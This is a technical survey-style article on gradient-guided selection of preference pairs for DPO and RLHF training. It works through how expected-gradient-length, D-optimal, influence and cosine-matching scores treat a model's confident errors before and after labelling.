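# Gradient-guided preference data selection and the model's confident errors

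## Preference pairs, gradients and confident errors

Gradient-guided preference data selection is a family of methods for choosing which comparisons to train a language model on. Each comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Developers use these pairs late in training to steer a model that already writes fluently towards the answers people want. Because annotation costs money and many pairs in large datasets add little, developers often send only some candidate pairs to annotators, or train on only some. Gradient-guided methods choose pairs using the model's gradients, vectors that measure how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the model's error on an example.

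Because the scores come from the model under training, they reflect its mistakes as well as its knowledge. When the model is wrong about a pair but unsure, the score can show that there is something to learn, but it may not when the model is wrong and confident. A developer who relies on the score could then pass over the pairs that would have corrected the model. Whether this happens depends on which formula the method uses and on whether the annotator has labeled the pair yet.

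### The DPO loss and its margin

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compares its subject with the older way of training on preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score r. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the language model's own responses, with a penalty for straying from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before preference training. The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption that an annotator prefers a response with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

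Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can do without the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an optimum of known form, in which the model's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalised. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

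Here x is the prompt, y a response, π the model under training, π₀ the reference model, and β a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Write y⁺ for the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other. What remains is the implicit reward margin:

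m = β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) )

The model's probability for the labelled ordering is p = σ(m), and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) on the pair is −log p. For a separate reward model, m is the difference between the two scores, and the same loss applies.

The margin measures movement away from the reference model. When DPO begins, the two models are identical, so m = 0 and p = 0.5 for every pair, including pairs on which the model is much more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. Let c be the logarithm of the reference model's probability of y⁻ divided by its probability of y⁺. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model ranks the two responses correctly by raw probability only once the loss on that pair has fallen to −log σ(βc). With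 β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss must fall to about 0.13, which means p must rise to 0.88, before the model is as likely to write the preferred response as the rejected one.

Confident errors, which are correctly labelled pairs to which the model gives a p near 0, can therefore appear only after some preference training or in a separate reward model. An experimenter who computes p at the start of DPO will find none, however bad the model's outputs are.

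### What one pair does to the model

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which is −(1 − p). The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters:

∇ℓ = −(1 − p) ∇m,  where ∇m = β ( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) )

The reference model drops out because its parameters stay fixed. Training steps go against the gradient, hence along ∇m, the direction that raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor 1 − p sets how hard the pair pushes. Rafailov and colleagues annotate it in their own equation as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", and they report that a version of the method without it can make the model degenerate. A few values show its shape:

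| Margin m | Probability p | Weight 1 − p | Loss −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.13 |
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.02 |

Training on a pair that the model already orders correctly and with confidence barely changes the model. A confident error gets nearly full weight, and if ∇m has the same length in both cases, its gradient at m = −4 is about 55 times as large as that of a confident success at m = 4. The weight levels off for larger errors, so between m = −4 and m = −40 the loss grows tenfold while the weight barely changes.

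By itself, the DPO gradient therefore favours confident errors. If gradient-guided selection neglects them, the cause must be something a method adds to this formula, such as a comparison with other examples, or something it lacks, such as a label.

### Gradient alignment and the influence function

The length of a gradient shows how far a pair would move the model, but not whether anyone wants the movement. Many methods therefore bring in a target set, a small trusted collection of examples that stands for the desired behaviour, and ask whether training on a candidate would lower the loss there. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, give the shortest derivation. Take one plain gradient step, with learning rate η, on a candidate z. To first order, the loss on a target example z′ changes by

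−η ⟨ ∇ℓ(z′), ∇ℓ(z) ⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the inner product is positive and the target loss falls. If they point in opposite directions, it rises. Averaging the gradients over the target set gives a single direction against which to score every candidate, and this score is the gradient alignment. In *LESS* the developer keeps the top 5 percent.

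Xia and colleagues ran into two problems that also arise with preference pairs. The first was that longer responses had smaller gradients, so the inner product favoured short texts and made the results worse. They switched to cosine similarity, which compares only the gradients' directions. The second was that the scoring is circular, since the gradients depend on the state of the model, which depends on the data already chosen. They dealt with this by first doing a short warm-up run on a random sample of the data.

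An influence function answers a related question about a model that has finished training: how would the loss on z′ change if z had counted slightly more? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the tool over from robust statistics, where it has the form

−∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It captures how strongly the rest of the training data limits how far the parameters move in each direction. Inverting it is infeasible for a large language model, so *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) follows a common shortcut and replaces it with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. Apart from the sign, this leaves the inner product of the two gradients again.

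Leaving out H⁻¹ can cause systematic errors. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and recomputed the influences without H⁻¹. Every training image with the same label as the test image then appeared helpful, although many were harmful. The size of this error will not carry over to language models, because the model is tiny and its inputs are unusual in that no pixel value is negative. The influences in this example also include a weight like the one in the DPO gradient, which gives more influence to points with high training loss, so outliers can dominate the result.

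### Before the label and after it

All these formulas require a known label, so they suit selection after labelling, in which the developer has a pool of pairs with recorded preferences, can compute m and p for each, and decides which ones to train on. Zhang and colleagues work in this setting. In selection before labelling, called active learning, the developer has prompts, two responses to each, and an annotation budget, and must decide which pairs to have labelled.

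Before a pair is labelled, nobody knows which response is y⁺. Suppose the model favours response A over response B by a margin of 4. If the annotator also picks A, the pair has a weight of 0.02 and is nearly useless for training. If the annotator picks B, the pair has a weight of 0.98 and pushes the model in exactly the opposite direction. The margin is the same in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell a confident success from a confident error. Selecting the pairs with the highest loss is therefore easy, but only after labelling. A method for unlabelled pairs has to use a guess in place of the label, and the most convenient guess is the model's own p. Evidence about selecting labelled pairs should not count, without further argument, as evidence about selecting unlabelled ones, or vice versa.

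### Blind spots and label errors

Confident errors matter most when they cluster in a blind spot, a region of inputs where such errors are common. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) describe an image classifier trained on images of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, so the classifier relies on it and has a blind spot for white dogs, which it labels as cats with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues call such errors unknown unknowns, and argue that ordinary active learning cannot find them because it is built to find low-confidence errors.

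Preference models have regions of this sort too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built hundreds of response pairs by having a language model rewrite responses to amplify one feature and leave the rest alone. In one pair, about the health benefits of exercise, one response explains that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the other makes much the same point in terms of hemodynamic homeostasis and adipocyte lipolysis. They collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and scored the pairs with four reward models. The reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness, and about 15 percent of the time for list formatting.

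The training data favored jargon only slightly. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted wrong orderings but not the size of their margins, so their result shows that errors are frequent in this region, but not whether they are also confident, as the term "blind spot" requires.

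A pair with p = 0.02 may be a confident error by the model or a label error by the annotator. The pair's loss and its gradient's weight and direction depend only on the prompt, the two responses, the recorded label and the model's parameters, so they are the same in either case. No score computed from that pair and that model alone can distinguish the two. That requires outside information, such as a second annotator's label or a trusted target set.

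Researchers have used the same quantity for opposite purposes. Koh and Liang flipped 10 percent of the labels in a spam dataset, then ranked the training emails by how much each one influenced its own loss. Checking emails in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random. They used a high score to find labels that needed correcting, whereas a developer looking for informative preference pairs would treat it as a reason to train on the pair.

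It is hard to say how often the label is wrong, because most large estimates rely on a model's judgement. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the Cleanlab software on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.09 percent of UltraFeedback, 38.97 percent of HH-RLHF and 47.77 percent of SHP as suspect. Cleanlab flags examples where a trained model's predictions conflict with the labels, so a flag alone doesn't show whether the label or the model is wrong. A model that could not predict the labels at all would also produce a rate of roughly one half, close to the figure for SHP.

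Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, reversed the labels on the 40 percent of pairs with the highest loss in a small, well-curated dataset. Training on those pairs was still harmful, which counts against mislabelling as the main cause. But reversing all the labels helps only if most of them were wrong, so the test could miss a large minority of label errors.

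Often there is no single correct label. *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, reports about 80 percent agreement among human annotators on a check of 300 samples, and treats that as high. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two pools of annotators who judged the same items and finds substantial disagreement on individual items, even where both pools rank the competing models identically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If the annotator and the model both prefer the same fluent but wrong answer, p is near 1, the loss is near 0, and the pair looks like a success even after labelling.

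### Two claims to test

The worry that gradient-guided selection neglects confident errors contains two claims, and they call for different measurements.

A method under-samples a region when the region's share of the selected pairs is smaller than its share of the pool by more than chance would explain. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 pairs, 500 of them in the region, and the method selects 1,000. Random selection would take about 50 from the region, give or take six or seven. A method that takes 10 under-samples the region by a factor of five, but taking 45 is within the range expected by chance. The experimenter must define the region beforehand, by features such as topic or jargon, because defining it by the selection score would determine the result in advance. If the pool has no pairs from a region, random selection will miss that region too, so its absence from the selected pairs isn't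 evidence of under-sampling.

Entrenchment means that errors in the region persist or grow stronger after training because of the pairs the method selected. One can test this by measuring the error on held-out, reliably labeled pairs from the region before and after training, then comparing the results with those of a second copy of the model trained on a random selection of equal size. Recording the average p as well as the share of wrong orderings helps, because a pair's p can fall from 0.3 to 0.02 without adding to the count of errors.

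The random comparison is necessary because errors also persist under ordinary training. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. At the lowest validation loss, fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the model had initially ranked wrongly by raw probability had flipped to the right order, although margins had generally grown. Some of the pairs that did not flip may be mislabeled, given how much of HH-RLHF Cleanlab flags. Either way, a developer who trained on selected data and found that nine in ten errors remained could not attribute this to the selection without that comparison.

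Neither claim implies the other. A region can improve with less than its share of pairs if pairs from elsewhere push the model in the same direction, and it can get worse with more than its share if the extra pairs are mislabelled.

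## What selection scores do to confident errors before and after labelling

The two responses in an unlabelled pair, A and B, have no natural order. If the model gives probability p to A being better, swapping the responses changes p to 1 − p, the margin m to −m and the gradient ∇m to −∇m, although the comparison is the same. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) include this in their definitions by requiring a pair's feature vector to change sign when the responses are swapped.

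A selection score should not depend on the order in which a pair's two responses are stored, so a score based on the margin alone can use only the margin's absolute value. A confident success with a margin of 4 and a confident error with a margin of −4 therefore get the same score.

Because of the symmetry, confident errors and confident successes get the same score, but whether that score is high or low depends on the selection method. Some developers select the pairs with the largest absolute margin, |m|, which brings in both. Most gradient scores fall as |m| grows, because of what they use in place of the missing label.

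### Guessing the label from the model's own belief

Expected gradient length, which goes back to *Multiple-Instance Active Learning* (Settles, Craven and Ray), ranks examples by how much their labels would change the model. Since the labels are missing, the developer averages the gradient length over the possible labels. The formula in Ko's lecture slides, *Active Learning* (2016), weights the gradient length under each label by the probability the current model gives that label.

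A preference pair has two possible labels. If the annotator chooses A, which the model expects with probability p, the DPO gradient has weight 1 − p. If the annotator chooses B, the weight is p. The expected length is therefore

p · (1 − p)‖∇m‖ + (1 − p) · p‖∇m‖ = 2p(1 − p)‖∇m‖

The score peaks at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.98 and ∇m has length 1. A vote for A would produce a gradient of length 0.98, but the formula multiplies it by the model's probability for that vote, 0.02, so it adds only 0.0196 to the score. A vote for B adds the same amount, with a gradient of length 0.02 and a probability of 0.98, which brings the score to about 0.039.

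If the model is well calibrated, so that 98 percent of such votes do go its way, the discount is correct and labelling these pairs is mostly a waste of money. In a blind spot, the discount is too large. If annotators there reject the model's favourite on 40 percent of the pairs, the average gradient length is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 0.40. That is about ten times the score and not far below the 0.5 of a toss-up. The score is too low because the method weights the possible labels by the model's own probabilities, which are wrong here.

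Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, make a single guess instead of averaging. Their method for classifiers, BADGE, treats the model's most probable label as the true one and computes the gradient of the loss in the network's last layer. Carried over to preference pairs, the guess is the response that the model favours, and the gradient has length

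min(p, 1 − p)‖∇m‖

Ash and colleagues prove that the model's most probable label gives the shortest last-layer gradient of any label, so its length is a lower bound on the true length. They present this bound as a conservative estimate of an example's influence. The bound is exact when the model is confident and correct. But if the model gives one response in a pair a probability of 0.98 and the annotator prefers the other, the true gradient is 49 times as long as the bound.

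A wrong guess at the label also reverses the gradient's direction. For binary logistic regression, Ash and colleagues show that on the decision boundary, the gradients for the guessed and true labels have equal length and differ at most in sign, so a sampler that measures diversity by determinants gives the same result with either. Away from the boundary, a wrong guess also gives the gradient the wrong length.

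BADGE then builds a varied batch by drawing each new example with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest example already in the batch. Squaring widens the gap between confident pairs and toss-ups. Suppose the batch holds one example with a gradient close to zero. A confident pair with a guessed gradient of length 0.02 lies at a squared distance of about 0.0004, and a toss-up with one of length 0.5 lies at about 0.25, so the toss-up is some 600 times as likely to be drawn next. Confident pairs are therefore heavily under-sampled, but not excluded. If the pool holds 100,000 of them and 1,000 toss-ups, the next draw has about a 14 percent chance of picking a confident pair, even though they make up 99 percent of the pool.

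BADGE still generally matched or beat the other methods when Ash and colleagues compared seven selection methods on image and tabular classification. But they measured accuracy over whole test sets, and that can rise while the model stays wrong on a small region of inputs.

### Optimal design and the logistic weight

D-optimal design comes from the statistics of experiments. The developer treats the model's parameters as unknown quantities and looks for the pairs whose labels would most reduce the volume of the region in which the parameters plausibly lie. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to DPO. They simplify the language model by treating only its last layer as adjustable. Each pair then reduces to one feature vector, the difference between the network's final representations of the two responses, and ∇m is β times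 that vector. The second derivatives of the loss over the pairs chosen so far form the matrix

H = γI + Σ p(1 − p) ∇m ∇mᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and γ a small constant that keeps H invertible. The plausible region shrinks as the determinant of H grows, and the candidate that raises the determinant most is the one with the highest

p(1 − p) ∇mᵀ H⁻¹ ∇m

The matrix H⁻¹ lowers the score of a candidate whose gradient resembles those of pairs already chosen. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic function, which is flat at both ends. Where it is flat, the predicted label probability barely changes over a wide range of margins, so the label would give little information about the margin. The same factor appears in the expected squared length of the loss gradient. If labels follow the model's predicted probabilities, this is [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²]‖∇m‖², which simplifies to p(1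 − p)‖∇m‖². For the first pick, when H = γI, the D-optimal score therefore ranks candidates in the same order as expected squared gradient length.

Kveton and colleagues give two algorithms, both of which weight pairs by p(1 − p). ADPO selects unlabelled pairs and refits the model as labels arrive. ADPO+ selects from a pool in which every pair already has a label. It fits a model to all the labels, then weights each pair without checking whether its label agrees with that model. A confident error that survives the fitting gets a weight of about 0.02, although its loss gradient has a weight of 0.98. Having labels in the pool therefore prevents this low weight only if the score uses them.

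Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same factor in a design that also chooses which annotator to ask. For a pair with a reward gap of u, a label from an annotator of reliability b scores b²s(1 − s), where s = σ(bu). They prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. With a gap of 2, for example, an annotator of reliability 1 scores 0.105 and one of reliability 2 only 0.071, because the more reliable annotator's answer is easier to predict. In a confident error, the model's estimate of the gap is large and has the wrong sign. The formula would then tend to send the pair to a less reliable annotator, even though correcting the model requires a trustworthy label.

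### The same three pairs under each score

The table sets ‖∇m‖ = 1 and H to the identity, and p is the probability the model assigns to the ordering the annotator will record.

| Score | Toss-up, p = 0.5 | Confident error, p = 0.02 | Confident success, p = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradient length, 2p(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Guessed label, min(p, 1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D-optimal design with weight, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
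| Known label, 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Before labelling, the confident error ties for last place, and after labelling it ranks first. Its gradient length is then 25 times its expected gradient length and 49 times the length of its guessed-label gradient. A developer who selects by gradient length after labelling will therefore over-sample both confident errors and mislabelled examples.

If a developer first uses expected gradient length to decide what to send to annotators, and then uses the known-label gradient to decide what to train on, the second filter can favour only the confident errors that passed the first.

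### Designs without the confidence weight

One way out of the symmetry is to leave p out altogether. The developer can score a candidate by

∇mᵀ V⁻¹ ∇m

where V is the sum of ∇m ∇mᵀ over the pairs already chosen, usually with a small multiple of the identity added. All three pairs in the table would then score 1 on the first pick. Afterwards a pair scores highly if its gradient is unlike those in the batch, however confident the model is. Das et al. (2025), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, developed a method of this type, APO, which Kveton and colleagues use as their unweighted rival. ActiveDPO applies the idea to gradients from the language model itself.

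To see what the weight changes, suppose that every gradient has length 1 and lies along one of two perpendicular directions, with only toss-ups along the first and only confident pairs along the second. With γ = 1 and the probabilities held fixed, the weighted design selects toss-ups first, but each one adds 0.25 to H along its direction, which lowers the score of the next. After 48 toss-ups the confident pairs score higher, and the design then alternates between the two directions. With γ = 0.1, this switch comes after only 5 toss-ups. The unweighted design alternates from the beginning.

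The logistic weight only delays the selection of pairs from a blind spot that has its own gradient directions, although the labelling budget can run out first. Kveton and colleagues use 4,096-dimensional features in their language-model experiments, so a head start of 5 labels in each dimension would take about 20,000 labels. The weight has a more lasting effect when toss-ups and confident pairs lie along the same direction. The toss-up then always scores higher, with a weight of 0.25 against 0.02 for the confident pair, until the pool runs out of toss-ups.

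Dropping the weight can make selection less efficient. Kveton and colleagues built pools of 65,536 pairs from image features, simulated the preferences, and measured the largest error in the model's margin over the whole pool. On the CIFAR-10 images, ADPO+ needed fewer than 16,384 pairs to reach the accuracy that APO reached with 32,768. ADPO+ had the advantage of fitting all the labels first. ADPO did not, but it was never worse than APO on this measure either. This is evidence against the worry about confident errors, because neglecting a region should raise the largest error in the pool. However, the test conditions were favourable, because the simulated annotator was a logistic regression on the same features, so some setting of the parameters was right everywhere.

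Their experiments with Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 are less informative on this point. The average margins reached only about 0.6. At that margin, p is 0.65 and the weight is 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25. Unless a few pairs had margins far from the average, the weighted and unweighted designs used nearly the same weights.

The theory has a similar gap, because its guarantees are weakest, or absent, at the probabilities that define a confident error. Kveton and colleagues assume bounds that keep every margin within 2β, so with β = 1 the model never gives the labelled ordering a probability below 0.12. Das et al. prove that their method comes within a logarithmic factor and a "non-linearity constant" of the best achievable result, and such constants grow as the flattest part of the logistic curve gets flatter.

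Zhao and Jun would move labels in the opposite direction. They object that D-optimal design uses only the width of the confidence interval around each pair's true margin, not its position. If the whole interval is above zero, the developer already knows which response is better, and narrowing it further wastes a label. Their criterion divides the width by the size of the margin, which favours near-ties. This is good advice when the intervals are right, and Zhao and Jun assume they can be, because in their setting some parameter vector reproduces the annotators' preferences exactly. In a blind spot, the interval may lie wholly on the wrong side of zero, and their method would then count a label on that pair as wasted.

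### Asking more than one model

The symmetry argument applies to one model's margin, so it can fail when a score combines predictions from several models. In query by committee, as Ko describes it, the developer keeps several models that all fit the labels collected so far and selects the examples on which they disagree. *REAL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares its own method with one such score, BALD, which gets its committee from a single network by switching off random parts of it. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If two models give A probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, the score is 0.60. If both give 0.5, it is zero. This reverses the order in the table, because a pair on which the members confidently disagree scores higher than one on which they are all uncertain.

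Swapping the responses leaves the disagreement unchanged, so the score still can't show which member is wrong, but it doesn't need to because the annotator will decide. The score can miss a mistake that every member makes, because two models that both output 0.02 also score zero, whether they are right or wrong. Models that share a base network and most of their training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Even separately trained models may do so, as suggested by the widespread errors on jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found across four reward models.

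A second model can also supply the missing label. Let p′ be the probability that it gives to A. The expected gradient length under its belief is

[ p′(1 − p) + (1 − p′)p ] ‖∇m‖

When the model under training gives A a probability of 0.98, the score is still 0.039 if the second model agrees, but it rises to 0.88 if the second model gives A only 0.1. Using the second model improves selection where that model is more often right than the first. Elsewhere, the developer pays annotators to confirm what the first model already got right.

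Chen and colleagues check the model's prediction for an example against its predictions for neighbouring examples. Their method, built for text classification, groups unlabelled texts by the network's representations, treats the most common prediction in each group as correct, and flags the texts with a different prediction. Each flagged text increases its group's share of the budget by one minus the probability that the model gives to the majority label. This is the known-label weight with the majority label in place of the annotator's, so a flagged text counts for more when the model is confident in its prediction. On five datasets the majority label was right more than 80 percent of the time, and the method beat eight alternatives, including BADGE and BALD.

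The method would do little for a true blind spot. If the classifier calls almost every white dog a cat, the majority prediction for that group is "cat", and the method flags the few dogs that the classifier got right. With preference pairs, a majority for "A" also means nothing, because "A" and "B" are arbitrary names. The developer would first have to orient the pairs, for instance by always listing the longer response first. Chen and colleagues also found that most errors in their tasks lay along the decision boundary, the region that ordinary uncertainty scores target. If the same holds for preference data, confident errors are a minority of all errors, though they could still dominate in some regions.

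### Scaling gradients to unit length

Many methods divide each gradient by its length or compare gradients by cosine, which has the same effect. For the DPO gradient, −(1 − p)∇m, this removes both ‖∇m‖ and the factor 1 − p, which measures the size of the model's mistake, and leaves only the direction. The label still affects the direction, because reversing the preference reverses ∇m.

Scaling gradients to length 1 affects confident errors differently depending on whether the developer selects pairs before or after labelling. Before labelling, when labels are guessed, a confident pair's unscaled gradient has a length of 0.02, against 0.5 for a toss-up, so scaling removes the confident pair's disadvantage. After labelling, a confident error's unscaled gradient has a length of 0.98, against 0.02 for a confident success, so scaling removes the error's advantage. When Xia and colleagues switched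 to cosine similarity, their scores also stopped reflecting how wrong the model was.

Scaling has a narrower effect in *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), which scores pairs by the gradients of the implicit reward. These gradients have no factor of 1 − p, so scaling can remove only differences in length. It helped on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions, but made little difference on TLDR, a dataset of summaries with more uniform lengths. Lin and colleagues first justify scaling by saying that longer texts have smaller gradients, and later by saying that they have larger ones. Either can happen, because the log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, so its gradient can grow with length, while a loss averaged over tokens tends to give smaller gradients for longer texts.

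The scores also depend on which vectors the developer scales. Scaling ∇m itself to unit length gives it the same length for every pair. If the developer instead scales the two responses' gradients to unit length before subtracting them, the difference has length 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between them. Pairs whose gradients point in similar directions then still get low scores, and pairs whose gradients point in very different directions get high ones.

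### When gradient lengths vary and directions overlap

The table uses the same ‖∇m‖ for every pair, but in real data it varies. Two nearly identical responses have nearly identical gradients, so ∇m is short and the pair scores low even at p = 0.5. In the last-layer model of Kveton and colleagues, a large margin often goes with a long feature vector, which would partly offset the confidence penalty. To score as high as a pair at p = 0.5, a pair at p = 0.02 needs a ∇m 25 times as long under the guessed-label score and 13 times as long under expected gradient length. It needs one only 3.6 times as long for the first pick of the weighted D-optimal design, because that score squares the length.

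Such differences can change which examples a method selects. In speech recognition work cited by Ash and colleagues, Jiaji Huang, Rewon Child and Vinay Rao found that expected gradient length picked very different samples from entropy. For two labels, entropy and 2p(1 − p) rank examples in the same order, so expected gradient length and entropy could disagree on preference pairs only because of ‖∇m‖. A developer can't infer from the probability factor alone that a method under-samples confident errors, and has to count how many it selects.

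Overlapping directions are harder to deal with, because they also affect designs that ignore confidence. In a network's last layer, the gradient for an example is a multiple of the network's representation of it. If the network represents white dogs and white cats similarly, their gradients lie along nearly the same line. Once the developer has labelled enough white cats, even an unweighted design gives a white dog a low score, because its gradient adds little in a new direction.

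This does no harm if one setting of the parameters fits both regions, because labels from the well-covered region then correct the other too, and the developer was right to save the money. But the labelled cats teach the classifier to associate white fur with cats even more strongly, and preference pairs could have a similar effect. Annotators may rightly choose the technical answer when a specialist asks and the plain one when a layperson does. If both kinds of pair have gradients along a shared "jargon" direction, labels from specialists' prompts will raise the margin for jargon everywhere. Liu and colleagues warn that the estimated rewards may be systematically biased when the representation can't express what people prefer. More labels from the same directions will not remove that bias.

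## Selecting pairs whose gradients match a target set

After labelling, a developer knows which way each pair pushes the model and can use a target set to judge whether the model should move that way. A confident error has a large gradient, so it tends to get a very high or very low score, depending on what the target set contains.

### The influence formula for DPO

Zhang and colleagues put the DPO loss into the simplified influence function, the one without the Hessian. Let p(z) be the probability that the model gives to the labelled ordering of a candidate z, and p(t) the same for a target pair t. With n target pairs, the score is

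(1 − p(z)) ⟨ ∇m(z), (1/n) Σ (1 − p(t)) ∇m(t) ⟩

where the sum runs over the target pairs. As before, a positive score means that training on z should lower the target loss.

The error weight from the DPO gradient appears twice, once for the candidate and once for each target pair. The two weights multiply to 0.96 when both pairs are confident errors (p = 0.02), but to 0.0004, about 2,400 times less, when both are confident successes (p = 0.98). Any target pairs that the model gets wrong therefore dominate the target direction.

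The candidate's own weight is never negative, so a larger weight makes positive scores higher and negative scores lower. A confident error therefore goes to the top of the ranking if it agrees with the target direction, and to the bottom, below pairs the model already orders correctly, if it opposes that direction. A target set can separate confident errors from label errors because reversing a pair's label reverses ∇m. If the target set holds similar pairs with correct labels, the correctly labelled candidate gets a high score and the mislabelled one a low score.

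The weights make no difference at the start of DPO, when every p is 0.5. Scaling each target gradient to unit length before averaging removes them, but scaling only the average does not.

### LESS and cosine matching

Current methods for matching instruction data by the cosine between gradients mostly derive from *LESS*. Xia and colleagues made the idea practical by training only a small set of added parameters and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also replaced each candidate example's raw gradient with the step that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would take, and summed the cosines over four checkpoints of the warm-up run.

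When the target set covers several subtasks, *LESS* averages the target gradients within each subtask, scores each candidate against every average, and keeps the candidate's highest score. A candidate needs to help with only one subtask to score well, so a small subtask whose gradient points in a different direction from the others still influences the selection.

The target sets were tiny, with only one example per language for TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark in nine languages. Training on the selected 5 percent of the pool still beat training on a random 5 percent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the whole pool in five of them. For a Bengali question, simpler methods retrieved other Bengali texts, while *LESS* retrieved an English example of the same kind of task.

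Later comparisons are less favourable to gradient matching. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted candidates into ten groups by their distance from the target set and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Target loss rose steadily with distance when they measured distance with gradients, but not when they used hidden states or text embeddings. On four of five tasks, however, the nearest group by text embedding gave better results than the nearest group by gradient, despite having a higher loss. The advantage over random selection also shrank as the number of training examples grew. Gradient matching lowers the loss on the target set, as the formula predicts, but any further benefit is less dependable.

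### PRISM and the opposite weights

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, argue for weighting target examples in almost the opposite way. Their method selects single instructions with responses, not preference pairs, but its target set consists of pairs, each with a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Let L⁺ and L⁻ be the model's likelihoods for the two responses, averaged geometrically per token so that length does not matter. The weight of a target pair is

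w = L⁺ / (L⁺ + L⁻)

and the score of a candidate z is

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ (1/n) Σ w ( ∇ℓ⁺ − ∇ℓ⁻ )

where ∇ℓ⁺ and ∇ℓ⁻ are the gradients of the per-token loss on the good and the bad response. The weight w resembles p but involves no reference model, so it can be far from 0.5 before any preference training.

Lin and colleagues reason that a small budget of training data can strengthen a good response the model already leans towards, because that response is close to the model's present behaviour. They argue that a response the model disfavours gives only weak guidance. Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model initially ranks wrongly gives this some support.

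The weights follow from PRISM's reward, the average of −log(1 − w). Let d be the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, so that w = σ(d). The reward for a pair is then log(1 + eᵈ), whose slope is w, whereas a DPO-style loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), whose slope has size 1 − w. Raising d from −4 to −3 adds 0.03 to PRISM's reward, and raising it from 3 to 4 adds 0.97. The same changes lower the DPO-style loss by 0.97 and 0.03, respectively.

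The reward does not account for how much correction a pair still needs. Bringing a clear error at d = −4 up to a toss-up at d = 0 gives a reward of 0.67, while pushing a pair that is already right from d = 4 to d = 8 gives 3.98. Pairs also appear "easier to strengthen" largely because of how this reward is defined. A step along a pair's own gradient raises d by an amount that depends on the length of that gradient, not on w.

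Lin and colleagues prove two theorems. One shows that the score estimates how much the reward would rise if the candidate counted slightly more in training. The other shows that, for parameter changes of equal size as measured by H, PRISM's direction raises the reward at least as much as the direction from equal weights. The same holds for the sets of top-ranked examples. Both theorems are correct to first order, but they hold because a function's gradient points in its direction of steepest increase. The same proof would show that the DPO influence direction is best for lowering the DPO loss. So a developer can't use the theorems to decide which objective to choose.

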